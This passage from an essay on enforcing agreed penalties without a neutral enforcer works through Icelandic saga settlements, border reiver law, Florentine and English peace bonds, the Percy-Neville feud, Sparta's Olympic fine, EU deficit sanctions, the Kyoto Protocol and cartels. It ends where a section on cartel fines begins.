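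Flosi's party then met Ingjald at a river and tried to collect the penalty. Flosi told him that his life and goods were forfeit, but offered to renegotiate. He would spare Ingjald in return for self-judgment, which meant replacing the fixed penalty with whatever sum Flosi chose. Ingjald refused. Flosi threw a spear and wounded him in the leg, and Ingjald threw it back, killed Flosi's nephew and escaped into a wood. The agreement had set the largest possible penalty, but Flosi could not collect it.

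At the next Althing, Njal's kinsmen sued for the burning. They had transferred one of the claims to Mord, who could plead or settle it as if he were the dead man's nearest relative. The two sides argued over procedure, including whether Flosi had escaped the court's jurisdiction by joining a chieftain in another Quarter. The case ended in a pitched battle at the assembly. Most of the survivors accepted a settlement only after the battle, and Kari went on hunting the burners before he too made peace with Flosi.

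### How far to trust the story

Scholars usually date *Njal's Saga* to about 1280, some 270 years after the burning, so nobody can have remembered who held up a scarf or what he said about it. The author probably took much of the legal language from written law and may have misunderstood some of it, and he arranged events to make a good story. The saga's figure of six hundred in silver is therefore poor evidence of what anyone paid.

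The sagas are better evidence of what Icelanders thought people could do in a dispute. Miller (1988), in *Beating Up on Women and Old Men and Other Enormities*, regards them as careful and intelligent descriptions of how people handled disputes in general. An audience that knew arbitration at first hand would have noticed a procedure that made no sense. That audience must have found Snorri's remark that people often failed to carry out banishments believable, whoever wrote it, along with the assumption that a creditor could walk away from a heap of silver. But we cannot learn from a story how often settlements broke down in this way.

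### Truce days on the border

The reivers, a large class of raiders on the border between England and Scotland, made a living by plundering people on the other side, but they had rules for settling their claims. Until the seventeenth century, each kingdom divided its side of the border into three districts called marches. According to Leeson and Coyne, neither country's ordinary law applied to people living on the other side, and no authority stood above both kingdoms.

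From the thirteenth century, disputes across the border came under a separate body of custom, the *leges marchiarum* or laws of the marches. Leeson (2009), in *The Laws of Lawlessness*, uses these laws to argue that people from different groups, even sworn enemies, can govern themselves without a state.

A victim of theft could first try to recover the goods himself. Under a rule called hot trod, he could follow the thief into the other country and kill him if he was caught in the act. The victim had to tell the people he met there what he was doing, so they would not mistake the chase for a raid. If he waited too long, stricter rules applied.

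Otherwise he brought a written complaint, called a bill, to a day of truce. The wardens, the officials in charge of the marches, arranged these meetings, which were supposed to take place every month. According to Leeson and Coyne, the English side chose six Scotsmen as jurors to hear the English complaints, and the Scottish side chose six Englishmen to hear the Scottish ones. The complainant's side had to pick the jurors from among the accused's countrymen, so his neighbours could hardly dismiss a verdict against him as an enemy's lie.

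By the sixteenth century, a complainant could also rely on an "avower". According to the reference article *March law (Anglo Scottish border)*, this was a countryman of the accused who was acceptable as a referee.

A convicted thief usually had to pay about three times the value of what he had taken. If he paid whenever a jury convicted him, theft became unprofitable once victims won more than one case in three. If he refused to pay, the border laws required a relative or another member of his clan to live with the victim as a hostage until he did. The hostage's family valued him more than his captors did.

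A clan that refused to pay could also refuse to give up a hostage. Leeson and Coyne argue that violence and reputation together made such refusals dangerous. Everyone knew that a murder could start a "deadly feud", in which two clans killed each other's members for years. The book version of Leeson's argument, *The Laws of Lawlessness* (2014), includes a milder sanction, "bawling", among the border's institutions. At a day of truce, a creditor publicly denounced a debtor who had broken his word, often with a glove on the point of a lance. As at the Althing, a public insult could start a fight as easily as shame a debtor into paying.

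### The crowns behind the wardens

Leeson's case is weaker than it looks because the wardens were royal officers. No ruler had authority over both kingdoms, but each warden answered to a king, who could order his own subjects to pay if he wanted to avoid a war. *March law (Anglo Scottish border)* notes that English and Scottish negotiators discussed breaches of the truce. The two families in the valley have no comparable authority over them.

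In one of the border's best-known disputes, men on both sides broke the rules, and it took pressure from one monarch on another to settle the matter. In 1596 Englishmen seized the Scottish reiver Kinmont Willie Armstrong as he rode home from a day of truce, when he should have had safe passage. The Scottish warden's officers demanded his release without success, so Sir Walter Scott of Buccleuch broke into Carlisle Castle and freed him. Queen Elizabeth then demanded that King James VI of Scotland punish Buccleuch, who went into English custody the following year.

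Royal officers could also make enforcement worse. Sir John Forster was an English warden for almost 35 years and became notorious for corruption, according to Clan Irving's *Border Reivers*. The same page, which is a weak source because it is on a clan website, describes raiding called "Ill Week" after Elizabeth died in 1603. The raiders claimed that a kingdom's laws lapsed between one monarch's death and the proclamation of the next. If they believed this, they did not expect border law to hold without a monarch. They may also have seen their last chance to raid, since James was about to rule both countries. Once he did, he abolished the border laws and used force against the reivers.

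Leeson and Coyne concede that the border customs did not come close to ending violence, but they count the customs a success for keeping people who lived by plunder from destroying one another. That is hard to test, because nobody knows what the border would have been like without them. The reivers also had another reason to stop short of destruction, since they needed living neighbours with cattle to steal. The evidence for particular rules is better. Borderers used juries and hostages over a long period, and would hardly have done so if they had never recovered anything that way.

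### Who did each job

| Job | Iceland | Anglo-Scottish border |
|---|---|---|
| Observing conduct | The killer, who announced the killing, and the neighbours | The victim, who pursued the thief or brought a bill |
| Judging breach | Courts, arbitrators whom both sides chose, or one party by self-judgment | Juries of six from each country, or an avower |
| Holding a deposit | Usually nobody, though arbitrators could demand immediate payment | The victim, who held a hostage |
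| Collecting the penalty | The winner and his allies, or whoever bought his claim | The victim's clan, with the wardens and crowns behind it |

People in both places could more easily find an outsider to judge a dispute than one to collect the penalty, because an arbitrator risked little by setting the sum and a collector who used force might be killed. Iceland comes closer than the Border to having no third-party enforcer, but even there the parties shared a law and an assembly where hundreds of people watched them shake hands on a settlement. Two enemies without a common court would have fewer ways to make an agreement hold.

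Surviving cases show that people sometimes paid fixed compensation without an executive to compel them, but not how often. Suppose families made a hundred settlements and twenty held. If scribes recorded half of those that held and a tenth of those that failed, a historian would find ten successes and eight failures and conclude that most settlements held. A settlement system that collapsed within a few years might leave no trace, whereas the Icelandic and border systems lasted long enough for people to write down their rules.

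Within each system, the sources may instead overstate how often settlements failed. Saga writers had little reason to write about a settlement that everyone kept, and wardens wrote to their governments more about raids and unpaid bills than about debtors who paid on time.

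## Peace bonds between feuding families: Florence and England

Icelandic awards mostly set compensation for killings that had already happened. In Florence and England in the later Middle Ages, enemies also agreed in writing what a party would owe if it later broke the peace, which made these terms true penalty clauses. Unlike Iceland, both places had officers who could seize a debtor's property, but it was much less certain that they were able or willing to do so against the most powerful families.

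### Making peace before a notary

In Florence, two enemies could have a notary draw up a peace contract, called an *instrumentum pacis*, which they sealed with a kiss. The historian Katherine Jansen studied 526 peace agreements from notaries' records of 1257 to 1343. According to Princeton University Press, which published her book *Peace and Penance in Late Medieval Italy*, Florentines used them for purposes ranging from ending neighbourhood quarrels to restoring exiles' citizenship.

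Italian notaries wrote peace contracts from standard forms. Each party typically forgave past injuries, promised to keep the peace, and accepted a money penalty for breach, which could go to the injured party, the city or both. A party often promised for his kinsmen as well as himself, which gave him a reason to restrain them, since he might have to pay if they broke the peace.

Notaries wrote the contracts before any breach, so the contracts don't record whether anyone ever collected a penalty. A payment would appear only in court records or a later receipt. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much it deterred anyone.

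Florence dropped all charges and fines if the parties had their peace notarised within a fortnight of the incident, according to Alexandra Lee's review in Reading Religion of Jansen's *Peace and Penance in Late Medieval Italy*. The parties still had to pay the notary, but a basic contract might cost only five soldi, whereas court costs mounted quickly. Most of the agreements in Jansen's sample were made within seven days of the crime.

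This meant the victim could sell his agreement to a peace. Suppose an attacker faces a fine of 10, all payable to the city. He would pay the victim up to 10 to agree to a peace, and the victim, who gets nothing from the fine, gains from any payment. Both have a reason to sign even if they still hate each other. An agreement made within a week may therefore show that the parties wanted peace, or only that the attacker wanted to avoid a fine.

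The attacker also received this benefit as soon as he signed, so it did not reward him for keeping the peace afterwards. If he attacked again a month later, only the penalty clause, a new prosecution or the victim's revenge could punish him. Reading Religion notes that signing did not guarantee peace.

A peace agreement could also end an offender's banishment. A man who fled instead of answering a summons could be banished and lose his legal status, so he might still want a peace long after the fortnight had passed. In one case, the parties made peace thirty-six years after a kidnapping. Jansen regards the agreements as a form of self-help in which neither side lost face. Saving face may have mattered as much to a proud family as the money.

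### A debt that disappears if the peace holds

The English used the conditional bond, or penal bond, under which the signer owed a debt that lapsed if he did what he had promised. If he acknowledged the debt before a court or in the Chancery, the office of the king's chancellor, lawyers called it a recognisance.

Suppose a man acknowledges in the Chancery that he owes his neighbour 100 marks (a mark was two-thirds of a pound). The debt lapses if he leaves the neighbour in peace for five years. A clerk enters the debt and the condition on the Close Rolls, the Chancery's parchment records. If the man burns down the neighbour's barn during that time, the neighbour can apply for a writ called *scire facias*, which summons the man to explain why officers should not take 100 marks from his lands and goods.

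The sums varied widely. British History Online's *Close Rolls, Henry VI* (1947) records that in October 1456 William Grey acknowledged a debt of 5,000 marks to Thomas Grey, on condition that he did not "vexe" or trouble him. In June 1458 a London merchant gave the king a recognisance for only 20 marks in a matter concerning a Portuguese ship, according to British History Online. People also used bonds to make parties obey arbitrators' decisions. A later roll in British History Online records that in 1462 Peter Marmyon bound himself for £500 to carry out whatever two chief justices decided in his dispute with Thomas Hardgrove.

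Powell's *Arbitration and the Law in England in the Late Middle Ages* (1983) describes a sophisticated system of courts that often could not keep the peace. Powell cites the historian D. J. Guth's view that most plaintiffs in actions for trespass and debt wanted an official record that would force the other side to negotiate, and never meant to go as far as a judgment. A bond on the Close Rolls could serve the same purpose.

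### The damages against Lord Egremont

The best-documented test of these bonds came from a feud between the Percys and the Nevilles, the two greatest families in the north of England. The Percys were earls of Northumberland, and Richard Neville, Earl of Salisbury, led the Nevilles. In August 1453 Thomas Percy, Lord Egremont, a younger son of Northumberland, set out with at least 700 men to attack a Neville wedding party at Heworth, near York. The bridegroom was Salisbury's son Thomas, and the marriage was likely to bring the Nevilles manors that had once belonged to the Percys.

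In the autumn of 1454 the Nevilles captured Egremont and his brother Richard in a fight at Stamford Bridge. Royal commissioners at York then ordered the brothers to pay damages, which Raphael Holinshed's sixteenth-century chronicle lists in a passage that appears in the University of Oxford's *The award made at Westminster on the three and twentith of March*:

| Payable to | Marks |
|---|---|
| Salisbury | 8,000 |
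| Salisbury and his wife Alice | 5,000 |
| Their son Thomas | 1,000 |
| Thomas and his wife Maud | 2,000 |
| Their son John | 800 |
| Total | 16,800 |

The total came to £11,200. Burwell, one of the manors the families were disputing, brought in about £38 10s a year, so the brothers would have needed about 290 years of its income to pay the total. Egremont could not pay and went to prison in London, but he escaped in 1456.

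The Percys also had reason to doubt that the commissioners were neutral. King Henry VI had suffered a mental collapse in 1453, and Richard, Duke of York, was governing as protector with Salisbury as his chancellor. The king recovered around Christmas 1454. According to British History Online's *Henry VI*, his circle then made clear that they considered York's recent actions partisan.

In May 1455 York, Salisbury and Salisbury's eldest son, the Earl of Warwick, attacked the king's party at St Albans. They killed the Duke of Somerset, York's chief rival, along with the Earl of Northumberland and Lord Clifford. All three left sons who wanted revenge, and the northern feud became part of a struggle for control of the king's government.

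### The Loveday settlement

Early in 1458 Henry called the lords to London to settle the quarrel. Peace meetings like this, called lovedays, were common in England. The lords brought about 3,800 armed men between them, and the city lodged the two sides apart. During two months of talks, Northumberland, Clifford and Egremont tried to ambush York and Salisbury on the road to Westminster, according to History of War's *Loveday of 24 March 1458*.

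Both sides finally agreed to accept the king's decision, and he announced it on 24 March. The *Chronicle of St Albans* preserves the full text, which includes these terms:

- York, Salisbury and Warwick had to provide St Albans Abbey with £45 a year for ever, to pay for prayers for the dead.
- York had to give 5,000 marks to Somerset's widow and children, and Warwick had to give 1,000 to Clifford and his brothers and sisters.
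- Salisbury and his sons had to cancel the 16,800 marks of damages and drop any claim against the sheriffs who had let Egremont escape.
- Egremont had to give Salisbury a recognisance for 4,000 marks, which would lapse if he kept the peace towards Salisbury, his wife, sons, servants and tenants for ten years.

Salisbury gave up less than it seems, because he had not managed to collect the 16,800 marks. The debt was also a poor deterrent, because Egremont owed it whether or not he attacked the Nevilles again, and if he could not pay it, another debt would hardly frighten him. Under the new arrangement Egremont owed nothing if he behaved, so he now had something to lose, although 4,000 marks was still about 69 years' income from Burwell.

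Because the 4,000 marks would go to Salisbury, he had a reason to accuse Egremont falsely. The king therefore required him to convince the chancellor and the two chief justices that Egremont had broken the peace before Salisbury could pursue the money.

*Loveday, 25th March 1458*, from The Wars of the Roses, reports that the leading lords on both sides also gave recognisances, as did a dowager duchess and a dowager countess. Salisbury bound himself to the king for 12,000 marks to answer for his sons Thomas and John. The new Earl of Northumberland and his mother bound themselves for the same amount.

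Henry added safeguards to the lords' bonds to the Crown. He promised never to pardon any part of the money without the consent of the party the bond protected. Otherwise, he could have forgiven the debt of a lord who broke the peace and left the victim with nothing. The victim would receive half of any money recovered and the royal household would receive the rest, which gave the victim a reason to report a breach and the king a reason to collect. But the royal council had to approve each claim, so the king's own advisers would decide whether his household got the money.

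### Paying with the king's debts

The award let York and Warwick pay the 6,000 marks in compensation by handing over part of what the Crown already owed them, rather than in cash. The Crown owed York wages for his service in Ireland and owed money to Warwick too. Somerset's family received the right to collect 5,000 marks from the king that York would otherwise have tried to collect.

York's claim, like an Icelandic farmer's, was worth more to someone who could collect it more easily. York was out of favour and the Somersets had friends at court, so they may have gained more than he gave up.

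The award also protected the Somersets' new claim. York had to hand over Crown debts that were "good and sufficient" and support any legal action to collect them, and he could not release the Crown from them without the Somersets' consent. But the award was better at compensating the victims than at punishing the men who had killed their relatives. Any money paid came from the king, and if the Crown did not pay, the victims got nothing even though York had complied.

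### Peace for a few months

On 25 March the lords walked in procession to St Paul's Cathedral. Salisbury walked with the new Duke of Somerset, and York with Queen Margaret, who had become a leader of the opposing party. A contemporary ballad told England to rejoice.

The lords carried out at least one term. In February 1459 the abbot of St Albans acknowledged that York, Warwick and Salisbury had paid the first year's £45. The Wars of the Roses' *Intervention in the Neville-Percy feud* reprints his receipt. This was the easiest promise to keep, since the sum was small and the abbey had no quarrel with anyone. A commentator wrote in the margin of Holinshed's chronicle that the clergy were sure to lose nothing by these disputes.

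The peace between the lords was already failing. Later in 1458 the government summoned Warwick from Calais, where he commanded the garrison, to answer charges of piracy. A brawl broke out during his visit, for which each side blamed the other, and he barely escaped to his ships. By early 1459 both sides were preparing for war, and they fought at Blore Heath that September. In November the king's party held a parliament without summoning York, Warwick or Salisbury, and it condemned all three as traitors. British History Online suggests that the organisers had meant to act against them from the start.

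Egremont died at the Battle of Northampton in July 1460, fighting for the king against an army that included Warwick. His bond had almost eight years left to run. It is unclear whether he had broken it, because he had promised to keep the king's peace towards the Nevilles, and by then the king was at war with them. He may also have had no part in the brawl of 1458, which by the usual account was between Warwick's men and servants of the royal household.

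### Why the money was not enough

Henry's weakness is an obvious explanation, but his government's changes of side did as much harm. The royal council had ordered both earls in October 1453 to stop their sons' feud, with little effect, and Egremont had escaped from a royal prison. No sheriff could easily have taken 12,000 marks from an earl with hundreds of armed followers. In 1454 Salisbury was chancellor while his family was claiming damages from Egremont. By 1458 the queen's party was in favour, and a chancellor whom the Nevilles did not control would help to judge Egremont's bond. Each side could expect more lenient treatment when its friends were in power than when its enemies were.

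The size of the sums explains the first failure better than the second. A penalty above the payable fine adds no deterrence without an enforcer, and where there is one, the limit is what the officers can find and take. Egremont had far less than 16,800 marks. The earls had great estates and much more to lose, but the sum in their bonds did not vary with the offence. If a lord's servant beat up a tenant of the other family, the bond might be forfeit, and after that the lord would owe nothing extra for a murder. Judges who foresaw this would hesitate to enforce the whole sum for minor breaches, and the lords could then expect to get away with them.

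Harsh terms can also prolong a quarrel. Crowland Abbey's disputes with the nearby villages of Moulton and Weston lasted throughout the fifteenth century, which Powell finds unsurprising because the settlements of these disputes were so punitive.

The main problem was probably that the lords stood to lose more than their bonds. York and Salisbury were still shut out of government after the Loveday, and Queen Margaret was trying to keep money from Warwick's garrison. The award compensated families for the deaths at St Albans but did not settle who would govern. Suppose a lord has land worth 100 and has given a bond for 10. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that his enemies will use the government to take all his land, his expected loss from waiting is 20. If attacking first would remove the danger, he does better to attack and forfeit the 10.

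He might not even lose the 10. If he wins the war, his own side will control the Chancery, and nobody will collect from him. If he loses, he forfeits all his land as a traitor, so the bond makes no difference. The bond can deter him only if the fighting ends without a clear winner and the courts keep working. A larger sum would not have solved this problem. A deposit with someone whom neither party could coerce might have helped, but it is hard to think of anyone in England who would have qualified.

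### The four jobs and the evidence from other bonds

In both places the parties mostly monitored each other. In Florence a notary recorded the agreement, and the city could judge offenders and collect fines. In England the chancellor and chief justices would judge Egremont's conduct, the council would examine complaints under the bonds to the king, and royal officers would collect any money due. Nobody held a money deposit, but the award gave the mayor of York a small role as a neutral holder of documents. Some followers of the Percys had earlier bound themselves to obey York or the Nevilles, and if those bonds were not returned to them directly, the mayor was to receive the bonds or written releases on their behalf.

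These agreements were closer to ordinary contracts than the Icelandic agreements were, because the parties expected a government to enforce them. In the English case, that expectation proved unreliable once the government had itself become one of the parties.

The Percy–Neville feud is a poor basis for judging all bonds. The Nevilles failed to collect the damages of 1454, and the bonds of 1458 did not prevent a war, but historians know these cases so well because the war followed. People also demanded the largest bonds in the most dangerous quarrels, so even if a bond always made violence less likely, those quarrels could still turn violent more often than boundary disputes between farmers who had given no bond.

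Ordinary bonds were common. Powell's notes cite nearly fifty places in the Close Rolls for 1409–13 and 1476–85 alone. Powell also found plenty of arbitration from the late twelfth century onwards, and it was still common in the sixteenth. Some historians, including Ralph Griffiths, whom Powell's *Settlement of Disputes by Arbitration in Fifteenth-Century England* (1984) quotes, have nevertheless seen the use of bonds and the popularity of arbitration as a sign that the legal system was breaking down under Henry VI. People would probably not have kept using bonds for so long if bonds had never helped to keep a settlement.

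That is only indirect evidence, because a bond that worked usually left no record except the original entry on the roll. A historian could take all the peace bonds from a few ordinary years and look for later writs against the people who gave them. Even then, a missing writ might mean either that the debtor kept the peace or that his victim was too frightened to sue.

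## Fines between states: Sparta, the euro area and the Kyoto Protocol

The lords who gave bonds in 1458 lived under a king whose officers could at least try to seize their land. Sovereign states rarely have anyone above them who can do that. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, sees little chance that anyone will force a state to pay damages for breaking an agreement, and notes that states usually exchange legal obligations rather than money. Even so, a few agreements between states have fixed a penalty in advance.

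### Sparta and the Olympic truce

The Greek city-state of Elis ran the festival at Olympia. A sacred truce protected Elis's land during the festival month, and a state that sent soldiers there owed two minas for each one. Two minas was 200 drachmas, or more than six months' pay for a soldier who earned a drachma a day.

In the summer of 420 BC the Eleans accused Sparta of breaking the Olympic truce by attacking one of their forts and sending troops into Lepreum, a town the two states were quarrelling over. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation), gives the fine as 2,000 minas, at two minas per soldier, which implies a thousand soldiers. The Spartans answered that nobody had yet announced the truce in Sparta when they sent the troops. The Eleans said it was already in force in Elis, where they always proclaimed it first. The Spartans replied that the Eleans would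 not have gone on to announce the truce in Sparta if they had believed the Spartans were already breaking it.

A neutral arbitrator might have settled the dispute, but Elis was both the victim and the judge, and the fine was to be split equally between Elis and the gods.

Elis softened its demand twice. It first offered to waive its own half of the fine and pay the gods' half itself if Sparta gave back Lepreum. When Sparta refused, Elis asked only that it swear, at the altar of Zeus and in front of the other Greeks, to pay later. Sparta refused again, although it would not have had to pay anything that day, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Swearing would have meant admitting in public that Sparta owed a fine for breaking a sacred truce.

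Elis then barred Sparta from the temple, the sacrifices and the games. Elis controlled the sanctuary, so it didn't need Sparta's cooperation to do this, as it did to collect a fine. But Sparta had the most feared army in Greece, so Elis needed soldiers even to keep it out. The young men of Elis stood guard with troops from three recent allies: a thousand men from Argos, a thousand from Mantinea and some cavalry from Athens.

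The Spartans sacrificed at home. A chariot belonging to a Spartan named Lichas won its race, but the heralds announced it as Boeotia's because he had no right to compete. When he walked onto the course to crown the driver and show that the chariot was his, the umpires beat him. Even then, Sparta kept quiet. Lichas evidently cared about the games, so exclusion hurt some Spartans, though not enough to make their city pay the fine. About twenty years later, when Elis had lost its strongest protector, Sparta invaded it, with the exclusion among its grievances, and forced it to give up control of neighbouring towns.

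### A deposit that comes after the breach

European Union (EU) governments that planned to share the euro worried that one of them would borrow too much and push up inflation or interest rates for the rest. An EU treaty already required them to avoid excessive deficits, normally those above 3 per cent of GDP (a country's yearly output). In 1997 they adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, which set the size of the penalty.

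Under the pact, the European Commission, the EU's executive, watches each country's budget and recommends action. The Council, made up of one minister from each government, decides whether a country has broken the rules and whether to punish it.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997) set the first payment at 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3 per cent, up to a limit of 0.5 per cent of GDP. A country with a deficit of 4 per cent would owe 0.3 per cent of GDP, or €3 billion if its GDP was €1,000 billion. The Commission would hold the money without paying interest. If the deficit was still excessive after two years, the Council would normally convert the money into a fine.

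The regulation calls this payment a deposit, but a state would hand it over only after the ministers had found a breach, so somebody still had to make the state pay. The two families in the valley had left their deposits with the monks beforehand.

The accused state had no vote on its own case, but the other ministers represented governments that might later face the same sanction. States without an excessive deficit would share the interest on the deposit and any fines, which gave their ministers some reason to be strict, but little if they expected to need leniency later. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a deposit of €3 billion earns €120 million a year, which several governments would have to split. The deposit itself would become a fine they could share only after two years, and only if the deficit lasted.

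### France and Germany in 2003

By the summer of 2003 the Council had found excessive deficits in both France and Germany. That autumn the Commission recommended giving each formal notice to cut its deficit, the last step before sanctions. The ministers voted on 25 November. The Court of Justice of the European Communities explained in *Commission v Council* (2004) that a notice needed two thirds of the weighted votes of the euro states, excluding the state concerned.

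In each case the other eleven euro states had 60 votes, and the Commission needed 40 of them. According to RFE/RL (2003), only the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain, with 20 votes between them, voted against letting the two countries off with a political warning. The states that favoured leniency had exactly 40 votes, enough to adopt a milder text of their own. They suspended both procedures and accepted promises to bring the deficits below 3 per cent by 2005.

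Ten of those 40 votes came from France in Germany's case and from Germany in France's case. If the rules had excluded both countries from both votes, the milder text would also have fallen short.

In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003), the European Central Bank said it deeply regretted the conclusions. The Commission sued the Council, because the treaty did not allow it to sue France or Germany at that stage of the procedure. According to the Court's own summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), it annulled the milder text because the Council had suspended the procedures on grounds that its own regulation did not allow, and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission.

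But the Court could not give the two countries notice itself. It held that when a vote falls short of the required majority, there is no decision for a court to annul. Daniel Gros, the director of a Brussels research institute, told the American broadcaster VOA that the Council still had the last word on fines. The euro area therefore had a respected court to judge whether the ministers had followed the rules, but the states had kept the power to impose penalties. The Council closed both procedures in 2007, after the deficits had fallen, and neither country paid a fine.

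### Making the fine harder to stop

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, EU governments tried to limit their own discretion over fines. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, part of a 2011 regulation, if a euro state was found to have taken no effective action, the Commission would recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP. The fine would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. Ministers who wanted leniency would now need a qualified majority, whereas in 2003 they had only needed to prevent one.

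The first test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (Council of the European Union, 2017) put Portugal's fine at €358,738,200. The Council found no economic emergency that would excuse Portugal and rejected the argument that a fine would stop the country from correcting its deficit. It cancelled the fine anyway, citing Portugal's large budget cuts between 2010 and 2014 and its promises of further measures.

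The Commission itself had proposed cancelling both fines. *Excessive deficit procedure*, a statement published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, reports that the ministers decided not to reverse this proposal. The voting rule was supposed to keep lenient ministers from blocking fines, but it did not stop the Commission from proposing to cancel them.

The parties renegotiated, exchanging the penalty for a promise to do better, and other governments could reasonably expect the same treatment. The leniency may still have been sensible. Portugal brought its deficit below 3 per cent that year, and a fine for an excessive deficit takes away some of the money a government needs to reduce it.

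### Smaller fines and the case of Bulgaria

In 2024 the Council of the European Union amended the 1997 regulation. The fine is now at most 0.05 per cent of GDP, but it falls due every six months until the state acts. The European Commission has proposed bringing the 2011 regulation into line with the smaller, more gradual fines. For a country with output of €1,000 billion and a deficit of 4 per cent, the three versions work out as follows:

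| Year of the rules | Sanction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deposit, convertible into a fine after two years | €3 billion |
| 2011 | Single fine | €2 billion |
| 2024 | Fine every six months | Up to €0.5 billion each time |

A smaller fine is easier for ministers to approve and for a state to pay. It could therefore deter states more than a large fine that nobody expects ministers to impose, but only if ministers do impose the smaller one.

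By late November 2026 the EU had not fined any state for an excessive deficit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* reports that the EU never imposed financial penalties under its budget rules between 1997 and 2012. The EU cancelled the two fines of 2016. It has fined states for misreporting their figures. Spain paid about €19 million in a case from 2015, and Austria about €27 million in one from 2018. In both cases a regional government had supplied false or incomplete data. Ministers may find misreporting easier to punish because few expect to be caught at it themselves, whereas almost any government may run a large deficit in a recession.

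Bulgaria could become the first state to pay a fine for the deficit itself. It adopted the euro in January 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Excessive deficit procedure* records that the Council opened a case against it that July. In November the Commission asked ministers to find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action. According to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*, this finding would trigger a fine of up to 0.02 per cent of GDP, and ministers were to decide on 11 December.

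The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg put the fine at about €25 million every six months. It also reported that Bulgaria's deficit was 2.3 per cent of GDP above the limit, so a year's fines would be less than 2 per cent of the excess. Fining Bulgaria would not show that ministers would fine a large state. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* lists France and Italy among eight countries whose open procedures the Commission left on hold.

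Withholding EU funds is a better way to collect. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* notes that the same finding could lead to the suspension of some EU funding. Such funds work much like a true deposit, because a state cannot refuse to hand over money it has not yet received. The EU had already collected this way in another field. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for keeping a coal mine open while a case about it was pending. Poland refused, and the Commission deducted the money from EU funds Poland was due to receive.

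### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol, also agreed in 1997, set limits on the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period. It also had to submit a plan for doing so and lost the right to sell emission allowances to other countries.

If a country may emit 100 units a year for five years but emits 110 a year, its excess is 50 units, and its allowance for the next five years falls by 65, or 13 a year. The extra 30 per cent is like interest on borrowed emissions, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years.

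Scott Barrett, whose model of treaties predicts few signatories when the gains from cooperation are large, criticised this penalty because the offender has to punish itself. If a country has failed to make the first cut, nobody can compel it to make a deeper one, and it can keep carrying the cuts it owes forward to the next period. It also helps negotiate its next limit. In the example, it could insist on a limit 13 units a year higher as a condition of staying in, which would cancel the penalty. If the others refused, it could leave the protocol on a year's notice.

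The penalty also had a legal weakness. The protocol required an amendment before any compliance procedure could have binding consequences, and its members never adopted one.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that staying in would cost C$14 billion, or about C$1,600 for every Canadian family, mainly because Canada would have to buy allowances from abroad. He also objected that the protocol did not limit emissions from the United States or China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended, so nobody calculated Canada's penalty.

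The C$14 billion was the cost of complying, not the size of the penalty. Canada had already said it would not accept a limit for the second period, so there was no future allowance from which to deduct a penalty. By leaving, it saved the money and kept whatever benefit it got from other countries' cuts. Unless it valued its reputation, the largest fine it would have paid rather than leave was therefore close to zero.

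### What reputation could do without a fine

Morrison argues that states deter most wasteful breaches reasonably well through informal sanctions, without money damages. In one of his examples, a treaty is worth $10 billion to a state when it signs, and complying costs it $7 billion. If the benefit then falls to $5 billion, the state gains $2 billion by breaking the treaty. It will still comply if it expects to lose more than $2 billion in other ways, for example because other states become unwilling to deal with it.

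Something like this may have happened in the euro area. France and Germany exceeded the 3 per cent limit, but promised to return to it and eventually did. Austria paid no fine when it faced a deficit procedure in 2009, but Brussels Signal's *EU opens deficit procedure against defiant child Austria* (2025) reports that people saw the procedure mainly as a disgrace for the country's politicians. The Council of the European Union's draft of the 2024 reform describes the procedure as "effective in influencing fiscal policy", though the Council was judging its own work.

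Deficits also fall when an economy recovers or lenders demand higher interest, so these cases do not show how much of the fall was due to the pressure. Austria was disgraced in 2009, yet the Council opened another procedure against it in 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit counts eleven EU countries with deficits above 3 per cent that year, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the pact.

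Kyoto offers somewhat better evidence. The countries that kept their limits for the whole first period all met them, including nine that had to buy allowances or credits to do so. Japan, one of the nine, spent large sums even though nobody could have collected a fine from it. But credits were cheap, partly because industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc, leaving countries there with far more allowances than they needed.

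Exclusion worked under the Kyoto Protocol in a narrower dispute. In 2008 the protocol's compliance committee suspended Greece from trading allowances because Greece's system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system, and the committee readmitted it the same year. Unlike Sparta, Greece could regain access by fixing a technical problem, without handing over money or territory.

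Like the Percy–Neville feud, these three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often states pay fixed penalties. They also cannot show whether the agreements would have done worse without a penalty clause, and they differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature. Elis demanded money from a rival during a territorial dispute, the euro states were judging close partners, and Canada could leave its treaty and lose little.

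## Fines among firms that cannot or will not go to court

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to hold back, usually by selling less or charging more than they would if they competed. Cartels harm their buyers, who pay the higher prices, and good enforcement only makes the harm last longer. Their methods matter here because cartels have had to enforce their agreements without courts. Under modern competition law, which also restricts what AI developers may agree with one another, a firm that sued a rival for selling too much would be confessing to an offence. Even where cartels were legal, members generally assumed that no third party would enforce their contracts, according to Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*

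Some cartels also recorded which firms had exceeded the agreed limits, by how much, and what they owed. Few feuding families or states left records this good.

### Four dollars a ton

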